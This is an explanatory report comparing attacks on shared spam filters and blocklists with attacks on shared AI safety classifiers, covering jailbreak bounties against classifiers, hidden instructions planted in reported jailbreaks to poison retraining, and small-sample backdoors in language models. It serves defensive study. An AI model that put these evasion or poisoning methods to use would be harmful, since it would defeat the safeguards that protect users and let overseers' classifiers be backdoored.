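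| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness in these tests belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. If so, the developers of the two weaker models could make them much harder to misuse without seeing any reports from rivals. The dollar amounts depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI believes a skilled attacker could find many more ways in. The gap between the models matters more than the dollar amounts, because anyone refused by a well-defended model can take the same request to a weaker one.

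## How do attackers adapt to a filter that many providers use?

Attackers blocked by a filter can move to a provider with a weaker one or look for a way past it. Spammers soon learned to get past filters by breaking up telltale words with punctuation and adding words typical of legitimate mail, and they tried something new whenever filter developers caught up. In evasion attacks like these, the attacker changes the message and leaves the filter as it is. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classes them separately from attacks that corrupt a filter's training data.

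### A game between a spammer and a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes evasion as a game between the filter's operator and the spammer. The operator gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and wrongly blocking a message counts as a loss 10 to 1,000 times as large as missing a spam. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses something with each change to it, because changes take effort or make the message less persuasive.

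The filter in the game is a learned one that gives each word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer's best plan has four steps:

1. Work out the gap, which is how far the message's total is above the threshold.
2. For each possible change, work out how much it would lower the total and what it would cost.
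3. Find the cheapest set of changes that together lower the total by at least the gap.
4. Make those changes only if they cost less than the spammer would gain by getting the message through.

Suppose a message's spam score must fall by 3 to get past the filter. Adding "syntax" would lower the score by 2 and adding "phoneme" would lower it by 1.5, and each addition would reduce the message's value to the spammer by 1. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" would lower the score by 3 but reduce the value by 4, because fewer people would respond. The spammer's best option is to add both words, which reduces the value by 2. A spammer will do this if a delivered message is otherwise worth 20, but not if it is worth only 1.5.

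An operator who knows this plan can work backwards. For each message *x′* that looks legitimate, the improved filter finds every spam *x* that the spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and adds up their probabilities:

probability of seeing *x′* as spam = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over all *x* that the spammer would change into *x′*

A message that contains just enough innocent words to pass therefore becomes suspicious.

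Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could make up to 20 word changes per message, or add 200 characters when paying by the letter. These are the results when a wrongly blocked message cost ten times as much as a missed spam:

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
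|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages, while the improved one blocked one in the synonym test and none in the other tests. A spammer who follows the plan rarely sends obvious spam unaltered, so a message that looks a little like spam but shows no sign of tampering is more likely to be legitimate.

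These results depend on the strong assumptions that each player knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and doesn't expect the operator to respond. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for more rounds, it never reached a stable state. The filter stopped treating the words spammers added as innocent, so spammers switched to others, and then the first words became useful again.

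### How many innocent words does it take?

A real spammer has to discover a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about it by sending it test messages. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how much work this would take.

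They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which learns each word's weight separately, much as Graham's did. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. They then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
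|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words that testing turns up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words that testing turns up | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Spammers had already added random dictionary words to their messages so often that such words made a message look more like spam.

The testing method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The spammer changes the accepted message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds a single dictionary word to this message, which the filter only just blocks, and sends it again. If it gets through, that word is a good one. Finding the best words takes many more tests, because the spammer also has to compare the good words with one another.

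A more accurate filter is not necessarily harder to evade. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, but attackers could beat it more easily by testing it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding randomness to the filter's answers doesn't help much, since an attacker can repeat each test and average the results.

Retraining worked much better. When spammers added up to 100 words to each message, the naive Bayes filter caught 63–87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter caught over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included the altered spam, both caught about as much as before the attacks. But the retrained filters were tested against the same word lists, and a real spammer would look for new words, so the defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find them by testing.

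### What spammers did in practice

Spammers tested their messages against filters before sending them. In August 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 16 servers behind Cutwail, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one group's control) that had at one point sent almost half of the world's spam. Their paper, *The Underground Economy of Spam*, reports that each control server had its own copy of the spam filter SpamAssassin. When a customer wrote a spam template, the software automatically ran it through SpamAssassin, and the customer could adjust it until it passed.

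Spammers could test a filter even when its code was private. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, explained in the blog post *Spam* (2004) that spammers opened accounts at AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail and sent themselves messages until they learned what got through. His team had long assumed that the random text in spam was meant to defeat DCC, Pyzor and Razor, whose software anyone could study. Then Mason found the manual for Send-Safe, a spamming program. It described the random text as a way to defeat AOL's version of such a system and did not mention the open ones. The makers of this program, at least, apparently cared more about how many mailboxes a filter protected than about whether they could read its code.

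In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues also found signs of testing in the Storm botnet. Nine of the 188 campaigns they recorded went to less than a tenth as many addresses as any of the others, and they believe these nine were tests of spam filters. They say the test addresses probably belonged to the spammers, which could help the police.

Spammers also looked up their own machines in blocklists. Infected computers that were not yet on any list sold for more, so both sellers and buyers had reason to check. Machines in the Cutwail botnet regularly checked several lists and reported the results to the control servers, so an operator could use the unlisted machines first and replace the others. About 13% of newly active machines were on at least one of the lists after an hour, 46% after three hours and 75% after six.

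But the list's operator could also learn from the lookups. *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence*, by Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon, examined 45 days of queries made to one copy of a large blocklist in late 2005. An ordinary mail server looks up the machines that send it mail, and other servers look it up when it sends mail to them. A machine that looks up thousands of others but is never looked up itself is probably not a mail server. The researchers therefore divided the number of addresses each machine looked up by the number of machines that looked it up, and treated a high result as suspicious.

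The machines with the highest results were themselves infected, and they were checking other machines that the researchers had not known about. The researchers had expected to find spammers checking whole botnets from a single computer. The busiest machine looked up 36,875 addresses. Only 12 of those had sent spam to the researchers' trap, but the trap received a tiny part of the world's spam, so many of the others may have been infected too. A list operator could use such lookups to find infected machines before they send anything.

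Ramachandran and colleagues also suggested giving false answers to suspected spammers, such as telling them that a listed machine was clean. This is risky because a legitimate mail server that looked suspicious would then accept spam or reject wanted mail. A spammer could also check the answers against another list.

### Who gains when anyone can test a filter?

The SpamAssassin developers argued about whether to keep their rules secret. One contributor to the project's wiki estimated that a rule loses about 80% of its effect within 16 hours of appearing on the public mailing list and is almost useless after a week. Another page, *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, argues that publishing a rule lets far more people test and improve it, and that some rules remain highly effective for months. These estimates probably describe different kinds of rules. A spammer can reword a message in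 minutes, but a rule that detects a quirk of the spamming software works until somebody rewrites the software and spammers install the new version. Mason conceded in the wiki discussion that visible rules were a problem, but thought the benefits of openness were also large.

Anyone who shares an AI classifier faces a similar choice between hosting it and releasing its weights. If the classifier runs only on its operator's servers, attackers have to test it where the operator can watch. Someone using Lowd and Meek's method would send thousands of nearly identical messages that the filter only just blocks or accepts, which few ordinary users do. An attacker who downloads an open-weight classifier can run the same tests without anyone noticing. But outside researchers can also study it freely and may report weaknesses that the developer missed.

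An attacker may not learn everything by downloading a classifier. Companies that use gpt-oss-safeguard have different policies, so an attack that works on the attacker's copy may fail against a given company's. Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers but left out some details for security, as Sharma and colleagues explain.

### When does a common filter help the attacker?

Suppose it costs an attacker *C* to find a way past a filter, and getting past it is worth *V* at each of *k* providers.

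- With separate filters, the attacker pays up to *kC* to gain *kV*, so the profit from attacking all of them is at least *k*(*V* − *C*).
- With a common filter, the attacker pays *C* once to gain *kV*, so the profit is *kV* − *C*.

Separate filters therefore deter the attacker if *C* is greater than *V*, but a shared filter does so only if *C* is greater than *kV*. A filter shared by ten providers has to be ten times as costly to beat as a separate filter would need to be.

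Attackers can justify more testing when a filter protects more accounts. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but 10,000 possibly too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Sending spam through a botnet cost about $100–500 per million messages, according to Stone-Gross and colleagues. At that price, even the 61,982 tests needed to find the best words against naive Bayes would cost only $6–31, not counting the work of setting them up and checking the results. Sending 10 million messages would cost $1,000 or more. For a provider with 1,000 accounts, even the quicker method would take three test messages per account. Small providers with their own filters may not be worth that effort, but they lose this protection if they all adopt the same filter.

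Beating separate filters may take less than the full *kC* because the same trick may work on several of them. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) argues that variety among filters makes one attack less likely to work widely. Lowd and Meek's results partly support this. With their best word list against naive Bayes, taken from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words to beat that filter but 735 to beat a maximum entropy filter trained on the same mail. However, another list, from Usenet discussions, could beat either filter with at most 257 words. Variety made the attack harder, but spammers did not need a completely new one for each filter.

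Sharing also helps defenders. Providers who pool their budgets can build a better filter, which raises *C*. They can also notice an attack sooner, since any of them may see it first. They can then repair the filter for everyone at once. A faster repair lowers *V* because the attacker has less time to profit.

Here is an invented example with ten providers. Getting past the filter is worth $1,000 a day at each provider, a repair normally takes ten days, and finding a way past one filter costs $15,000:

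| Arrangement | Attacker's cost | Attacker's gain | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate filters, each needing a new attack | $150,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| One common filter, no better than the others | $15,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| A common filter that costs four times as much to beat | $60,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| A common filter repaired in two days | $15,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
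| A common filter with both improvements | $60,000 | $20,000 | −$40,000 |

If pooling makes the filter *m* times as costly to beat and repairs *s* times as fast, it removes the attacker's profit when

*m* × *s* ≥ *kV* ÷ *C*

In the example, the right-hand side is 100,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 6.7. Neither improvement is enough alone, since *m* is 4 and *s* is 5, but their product is 20, which is more than 6.7.

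The result also depends on how good the separate filters were. If each had cost only $5,000 to beat, the attacker would have made a profit of $50,000 from all ten. A shared filter with both improvements would reduce that to zero. Providers with weak filters therefore have more to gain from sharing than those whose filters already deter attackers.

Kaspersky's *Contemporary spammer technologies* describes spammers hurrying to send about a million messages before security companies update their filters, so the speed of updates matters. But sharing a filter doesn't always make updates faster. SpamAssassin contributors complained that new rules had to wait for the program's next release, by which time many had lost much of their value. Downloaded AI classifiers have a similar weakness, since each provider has to install corrections itself.

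The calculation is different for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A spammer earns more from every additional mailbox, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one AI model to provide them. That person gains *V* rather than *kV* and pays only the cost of beating the weakest provider, which was $58 in FAR.AI's comparison. Sharing a strong classifier could help a great deal here if every company with a sufficiently capable model used it. Attackers who sell jailbreaks or run many accounts are more like spammers, and they would gain more from a weakness shared by several companies.

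### How hard are AI classifiers to beat?

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers gives some idea of *C* for AI. It resembles the spam research in two ways. The developers try to anticipate evasion, as Dalvi and colleagues did, by generating their own attacks and training the classifiers on them. They can also change the written rules, generate new examples and retrain, which is the remedy Lowd and Meek recommended.

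For the first version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to work on ten dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between roughly 3,200 and 7,400) and earning $95,000 in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers knew how the system was built and received feedback on their first attempts, so they had more help than most real attackers would.

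The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, but the testers never attacked that version.

The second paper closed this gap by having people attack systems with low refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

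| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A smaller classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
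| A check inside the main model first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation, while the evidence on security is less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This is stronger evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. The refusal rate improved less than the first paper's 0.38% suggests, because the older design's rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

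Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final design and had one partial success, a high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it took 30 hours, but an attacker could not count on finding one that quickly. Determined testers have still found ways past AI companies' classifiers.

Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Spammers face a similar problem, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. However, the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

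A classifier shared by several companies would probably attract more effort from attackers than these tests did. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might find stronger attacks if they had more to gain, and attackers would gain more from an attack that works on several companies' models than from one that works only on Claude.

Other companies could not copy the final design exactly, because its first check uses the internal calculations of the model it protects. Each company would have to train that check for its own model, though they could share the rules and training examples. This may be an advantage if they also share the separate classifier, because an attacker who learned to beat it would still have to get past a different check at each company. The check and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks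 than either did alone.

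## Can attackers corrupt the data behind a shared filter?

An attacker can poison a filter instead of evading it, by feeding it false data that makes it misclassify later messages. Shared filters are vulnerable to this because they learn from incoming mail, spamtraps and user reports, and attackers can send mail and report messages like anyone else.

### Kinds of attack on a learning system

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a classification of attacks on learning systems in 2006, and Barreno and colleagues extended it in 2010. It describes each attack by three features:

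- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes in a finished filter.
- Violation: an integrity attack gets abuse through, while an availability attack gets legitimate messages blocked.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one message or a narrow group of messages, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad range.

Here is how attacks on email fit the first two features. Most of them can be either targeted or indiscriminate.

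| | To get spam through (integrity) | To get legitimate mail blocked or lost (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| By changing what the filter learns (causative) | Reporting spam as "not spam" | Filling spam with ordinary words so that the filter learns to distrust them; getting an innocent server onto a blocklist |
| By exploiting a finished filter (exploratory) | Adding innocent words; testing templates against SpamAssassin | Forging someone's address on spam so that bounces and angry replies bury their real mail |

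Barreno and colleagues illustrate the top left cell with a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message containing the same words in a different order. A filter that ignores word order may then learn to treat those words as innocent.

How much bad data does an attacker need? Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case answer that Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993. If a learner has to reach an error rate of *ε*, an attacker with full control over a share *β* of its training examples can generally prevent this when

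*β* ≥ *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

The more accurate a filter has to be, the less bad data it can tolerate. The limit is just under 1% of the examples for an error rate of 1%, and just under 0.1% for an error rate of 0.1%.

### Teaching a filter to block good mail

Nelson and colleagues, from the same group, attacked SpamBayes in an experiment. Their "contamination assumption" was that an attacker can get messages into the training data, which is realistic for an organisation that retrains its filter every week on all the mail it receives. They let the attacker write the text of a message but not its headers, and they trained SpamBayes on the attack messages only as spam. Those labels were correct, so checking them would not have helped.

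In their dictionary attack, each message contains a huge number of ordinary words. SpamBayes sees those words in spam and raises their spam scores. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and a client's name occurs in five of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. By Robinson's formula, the name has a score of 0.08, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. Now 20 attack messages that include the name, about 1% of the total, enter the training data:

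- *p(w)* = (20 ÷ 1,020) ÷ (20 ÷ 1,020 + 5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.80
- *f(w)* = (0.5 + 25 × 0.80) ÷ 26 ≈ 0.79

The client's name is now evidence of spam. The scores of more common words change much less. The score for "Lisp", which occurred in 200 legitimate messages in the earlier example, would rise only from 0.002 to 0.09. The attack therefore does the most damage to the rare names and terms that distinguish one organisation's mail from everyone else's.

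Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When each attack message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack messages using words from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. A spammer could benefit if people got so tired of searching for lost mail that they turned the filter off.

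Their focused attack aims to block one particular message. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the competitor's bid goes to the spam folder. In a test with 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target changed how SpamBayes classified it 60% of the time. Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attack on training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which the attacker controlled 1%:

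| Share of the target's words guessed | Target classified as legitimate | As unsure | As spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

About ten messages were enough to keep most targets out of the "legitimate" category, even if the attacker knew less than a third of the text.

### What the defences cost

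Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One, which they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Train a small filter on a sample of trusted messages.
2. Train another on the same sample plus the new message.
3. Compare their errors on other messages whose labels are known.
4. Discard the new message if it clearly increases the errors.

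RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the original test without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. In the larger test by Barreno and colleagues, it again caught every attack message but also discarded about 3% of ordinary training mail. When there was no attack, using RONI reduced the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly from 97% to 95%, though it raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Training with RONI took about 100 times as long as without it. RONI could also slow the filter's learning, because it may reject new kinds of spam that look too different from earlier spam.

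RONI mostly failed against focused attacks, removing only 25% of the attack messages even when the attacker knew every word of the target message. These attacks affect a message that has not arrived yet, so tests on earlier mail show little damage.

The other defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so a filter might still separate the two at a higher threshold. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the messages and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. SpamBayes then never marked legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, it marked almost all spam as unsure, which would have left users to sort that spam themselves.

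Justin Mason, the SpamAssassin developer, forwarded the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list, noting that a similar attack had appeared in a technical report four years earlier and that he had not seen spammers use it since (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). One likely reason is that a spammer who ruins a filter does all the work but helps every other spammer too, whereas one who evades it is the only one to benefit.

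Mason thought RONI might be worth adding anyway. In a reply also titled *interesting paper*, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained the filter by hand.

Mason also suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. This looks useful against attacks that rely on very long messages. According to Nelson and colleagues, 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages together, which makes each about 300 times as long as an average original message. With a limit of 1,000 words, an attacker would need 90 messages to include each of the 90,000 words once. The limit would do little to stop a focused attack, which fits easily into messages of normal length.

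### Getting innocent servers onto blocklists

Spamtraps depend on secrecy. Li and colleagues found that outsiders could recognise many of them, because traps exist only to receive mail and their operators had set them up differently from ordinary mailboxes. Anyone who knows of a trap can try to get an innocent server to send mail to it, which isn't difficult because many websites and mail services send messages to whatever address a user gives them. The blocklist's operator then treats that server as a spammer.

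Li and colleagues tested this only on their own servers and domains, which had sent no spam. Of the 29 blocklist operators they studied, 14 listed a test server within a day, and most of the listings lasted a week or more. An attacker could also get the same server listed repeatedly, and some operators keep a server listed longer if it has been listed before.

Evidence from partners was also vulnerable. Two operators listed a test server after it sent mail to organisations that share data with them. Those partners may have reported accurately, but the listing was still wrong. Three operators, including Spamhaus, also listed domains whose names the researchers had forged on mail from another server. Four domain registries, which together manage 51 domain endings such as .xyz and .online, appear to delete many blocklisted domains, so a false listing could also take down a website.

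Li and colleagues argue that this could work against a large mail company. Most of the popular mail servers they tracked had been on some list within two months, so list operators evidently don't exempt them. This evidence is indirect, because an established server that sends millions of legitimate messages might need to hit traps far more often than a new test server before anyone lists it. But Coremail's customers had already got its servers onto Spamhaus's lists, apparently with little more than typing errors.

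The researchers warned all 14 operators, and five acknowledged the problem. SPFBL promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the weakness but had difficulty affording a defence, while GBUdb and SURBL thought it hardly affected them. Li and colleagues recommend making traps look more like ordinary mailboxes, verifying who sent a message, checking samples of the content, and waiting for evidence from several traps. Waiting would slow the lists, though, and reacting within minutes helps against senders who soon disappear.

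### False reports from users

Spammers have also tried to mislead Gmail's filter. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports there were or how much they affected the filter.

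"Not spam" reports are a good target for attackers because honest users send so few. At the provider that Zheleva and colleagues studied, 30,000 false reports a day would have made up half of "not spam" reports but only 2% of spam reports.

People also use false reports to harm others. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor. He advises designers to assume that someone will abuse any feedback system, and never to penalise anyone based on reports alone.

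To protect the training data, he recommends three measures:

- Limit how many examples each user or IP address can contribute, or give less weight to each additional one.
- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their decisions before switching.
- Keep a carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages that a new classifier must get right before launch.

A limit per user is less effective if an attacker controls many accounts, even alongside trust scores, which those accounts can earn.

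AI providers would face the same problem if they retrained their classifiers on user complaints, since an attacker can easily pose as a user whose request was wrongly blocked. These complaints are still valuable, but someone has to read each blocked request before the classifier learns from it.

### Poisoning a safety classifier through reported jailbreaks

A provider that discovers a new jailbreak may have too few examples of it to train a classifier well. In a method called Rapid Response, an AI model writes variations of each example, and the provider retrains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

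An attacker can hide instructions in a reported jailbreak, because the model that writes variations of the jailbreak has to read it. Huang and colleagues tested this on their own copy of the process, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models writing the variations. The training set contained 3,000 variations of jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless requests. The Gemini models wrote about three variations of each reported jailbreak, so 18 poisoned reports were enough to corrupt about 1% of the training set. The attacker could not change the harmless examples or any labels, and each poisoned report still had to work as a real jailbreak.

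| What the attacker wanted | Result with about 1% poisoned data |
|---|---|
| Block multiple-choice questions | The classifier flagged 100% of them |
| Block questions about professional law | It flagged 98% of them |
| Block requests that mention ChatGPT | It flagged 98% of them, compared with 19% of those that mention Claude |
| Let harmful requests through if they contain a chosen cue | It missed up to 96% of them |

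Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of the harmless questions. The ChatGPT result resembles the focused attack on a competitor's bid. A company could use the same trick to convince a rival's customers that the rival's AI model refuses everything, or to make the classifier block requests about a competitor's product.

Huang and colleagues then had another model screen the reports before they were used. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned reports to get 18 accepted, and a limit on reports per contributor could prevent that. But an attacker who discovered which versions pass the screen would need far fewer, and the screen missed 24% of one type of poisoned report.

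Replacing Gemini with a model trained to resist hidden instructions worked better as a defence, cutting the share of law questions the classifier flagged from 98% to zero. The researchers caution that they used fixed, handwritten attacks and that better attacks have beaten similar defences. They tested how much damage poisoned reports can do once they get into the process, but not how often an attacker could get them into a real company's process. Before publishing, they informed the companies they thought might be affected.

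### Does a bigger pool dilute the poison?

In SpamBayes, as the pool of training mail grows, an attacker has to send more messages to have the same effect. If the organisation in the earlier example had ten times as much mail, with the client's name in 50 legitimate messages, the same 20 attack messages would raise the name's score to only 0.29 instead of 0.79.

Language models seem to behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To create a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger, they added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At all four sizes, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, which learned from more than 20 times as much clean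 text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a model would obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and adding clean examples made little difference. But in one experiment, further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors in the main experiment as simple and meant to cause low-stakes behaviour. Attackers may need a different number of poisoned examples for more complicated backdoors or larger models.

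Safety classifiers are often fine-tuned language models, so this could affect them too. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on the type of classifier that Anthropic uses. They found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could install a backdoor, however large the training set. Under some conditions the backdoor also made the classifier less robust, which might help a provider notice a problem.

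Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

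Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the model could link the German to either one. Clean examples of the same task without the name lead it to link the German to the name. The effect also occurred in a small image classifier trained on digits, some of which had a white patch and a false label. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised its error rate on other digits with the patch from 9.8% to 60.5%. Nobody has yet shown this in a safety classifier that learns from several companies' reports. But the pooled reports would contain the same mix if one company's included poisoned examples and the others' included similar clean ones.

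### What a pool of AI providers would have to check

These results make some ordinary precautions less useful. Bursztein advises against letting a small group supply a large share of the training data. But in a pool of one million examples, even a limit of 1% per member would allow each member 10,000, or 40 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. A pool would need to limit the number of examples from each original source and count all the variations generated from one report together.

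Restricting membership also solves only part of the problem. The companies that exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum know one another, and none could easily flood the others with false reports unnoticed. But many jailbreaks presumably come from users or outside testers, so an honest member could pass on a poisoned one, just as blocklist operators' partners passed on misleading evidence about the test servers. Each report therefore needs to record where the text came from as well as which member submitted it.

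Checking labels can catch false "not spam" reports, because a reviewer can see that the message is spam, but it does not stop the attacks by Nelson and colleagues or by Huang and colleagues, which used correctly labeled texts. To catch those, a reviewer would have to consider what else the classifier could learn from each text. Clarke and colleagues also found that testing one member's contribution by itself can miss a problem that appears only in the full mixture, so the pool's operator should test the classifier trained on everyone's contributions.

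How far a poisoned report spreads depends on what the providers share. If they share one trained classifier, they all get the same backdoor. If they exchange only jailbreaks, each can screen them and train its own classifier. One poisoned report could still affect several classifiers if providers generate synthetic examples from it, but hidden instructions that work on the model one provider uses to generate them may fail on another's. Removing the report is also harder than removing a false entry from a blocklist, because every provider that trained on it has to find the examples derived from it and retrain without them.

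A good way to catch wrongful blocks would be to run the old and new classifiers on each provider's own traffic and compare the results. If the old one flagged almost no requests that mention a product and the new one flags almost all of them, a provider with enough such requests will notice. A backdoor that lets harmful requests through is harder to find because ordinary traffic may never contain the cue that activates it.

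## What happens when a filter that everyone uses fails?

A shared filter can fail even if nobody has corrupted its data. An attack may overwhelm its servers, its owner may close it, or its developers may publish a faulty rule. The filter fails open if it lets everything through and fails closed if it blocks everything.

An empty blocklist fails open, letting all mail through, because no sender is listed. A list whose servers have stopped responding usually fails open too, but only after each lookup times out. Lewis (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, a message to other network engineers, recalls that when MAPS ended free access, these waits delayed mail and put mail servers under heavy load. A list that answers every query fails closed, blocking all mail, because most mail servers treat any answer as a listing.

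### Dead lists that blocked everyone

Joe Jared's company Osirusoft published a list of open relays. It also hosted SPEWS, which listed whole blocks of addresses when a network would not act against its spammers. In August 2003 a distributed denial-of-service attack flooded several anti-spam services with traffic from many machines at once. *Spammers launch major denial of service attack* (Rossi, 2003) reports that up to 100,000 hijacked computers took part and that Osirusoft was receiving about a gigabit of data per second. Jared tried moving to other addresses, but that didn't help.

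On 26 August Jared gave up and made the list answer every query with 127.0.0.2, the code that normally means an address is listed. Welty (2003) warned other engineers that evening, noting that anyone who still used the list "won't receive this". Scheidell (2003), in *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*, passed on a report that the US Federal Trade Commission was among those rejecting all mail. He thought at first that someone had broken into the list.

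Lewis considered Jared's entry "much worse" than emptying the list or switching off its servers. The entry also let mail servers reuse each answer for 24 hours, so some would have kept rejecting mail for up to a day even if Jared had removed it immediately.

Jared explained on OsiruSoft's website that lookups were still hitting his network at an enormous rate, and that "No response means that the problem gets ignored." When a list fails open, mail still gets through, so its users have no reason to stop querying it and its owner has to keep handling the traffic. But blocking all mail did not make everyone stop either. In May 2008, almost five years later, the website still carried Jared's complaint that people "insist on using the data".

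Using several lists gave limited protection because the attackers targeted more than one. SpamCop went offline temporarily. By the end of September, Monkeys.com and OpenRBL had gone down too, according to a post on the NANOG mailing list, and the owner of another list, Compu.net, closed it before attackers could take it down.

ORDB, another list of open relays, closed on 18 December 2006. For 15 months, lookups timed out. On 25 March 2008, its servers began to report every address as an open relay, according to *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008). Mail servers that still checked the list rejected all incoming mail, including mail from Gmail. Many filters used ORDB by default, so some administrators had probably never chosen it. Siles's mail provider didn't remove it until the next day.

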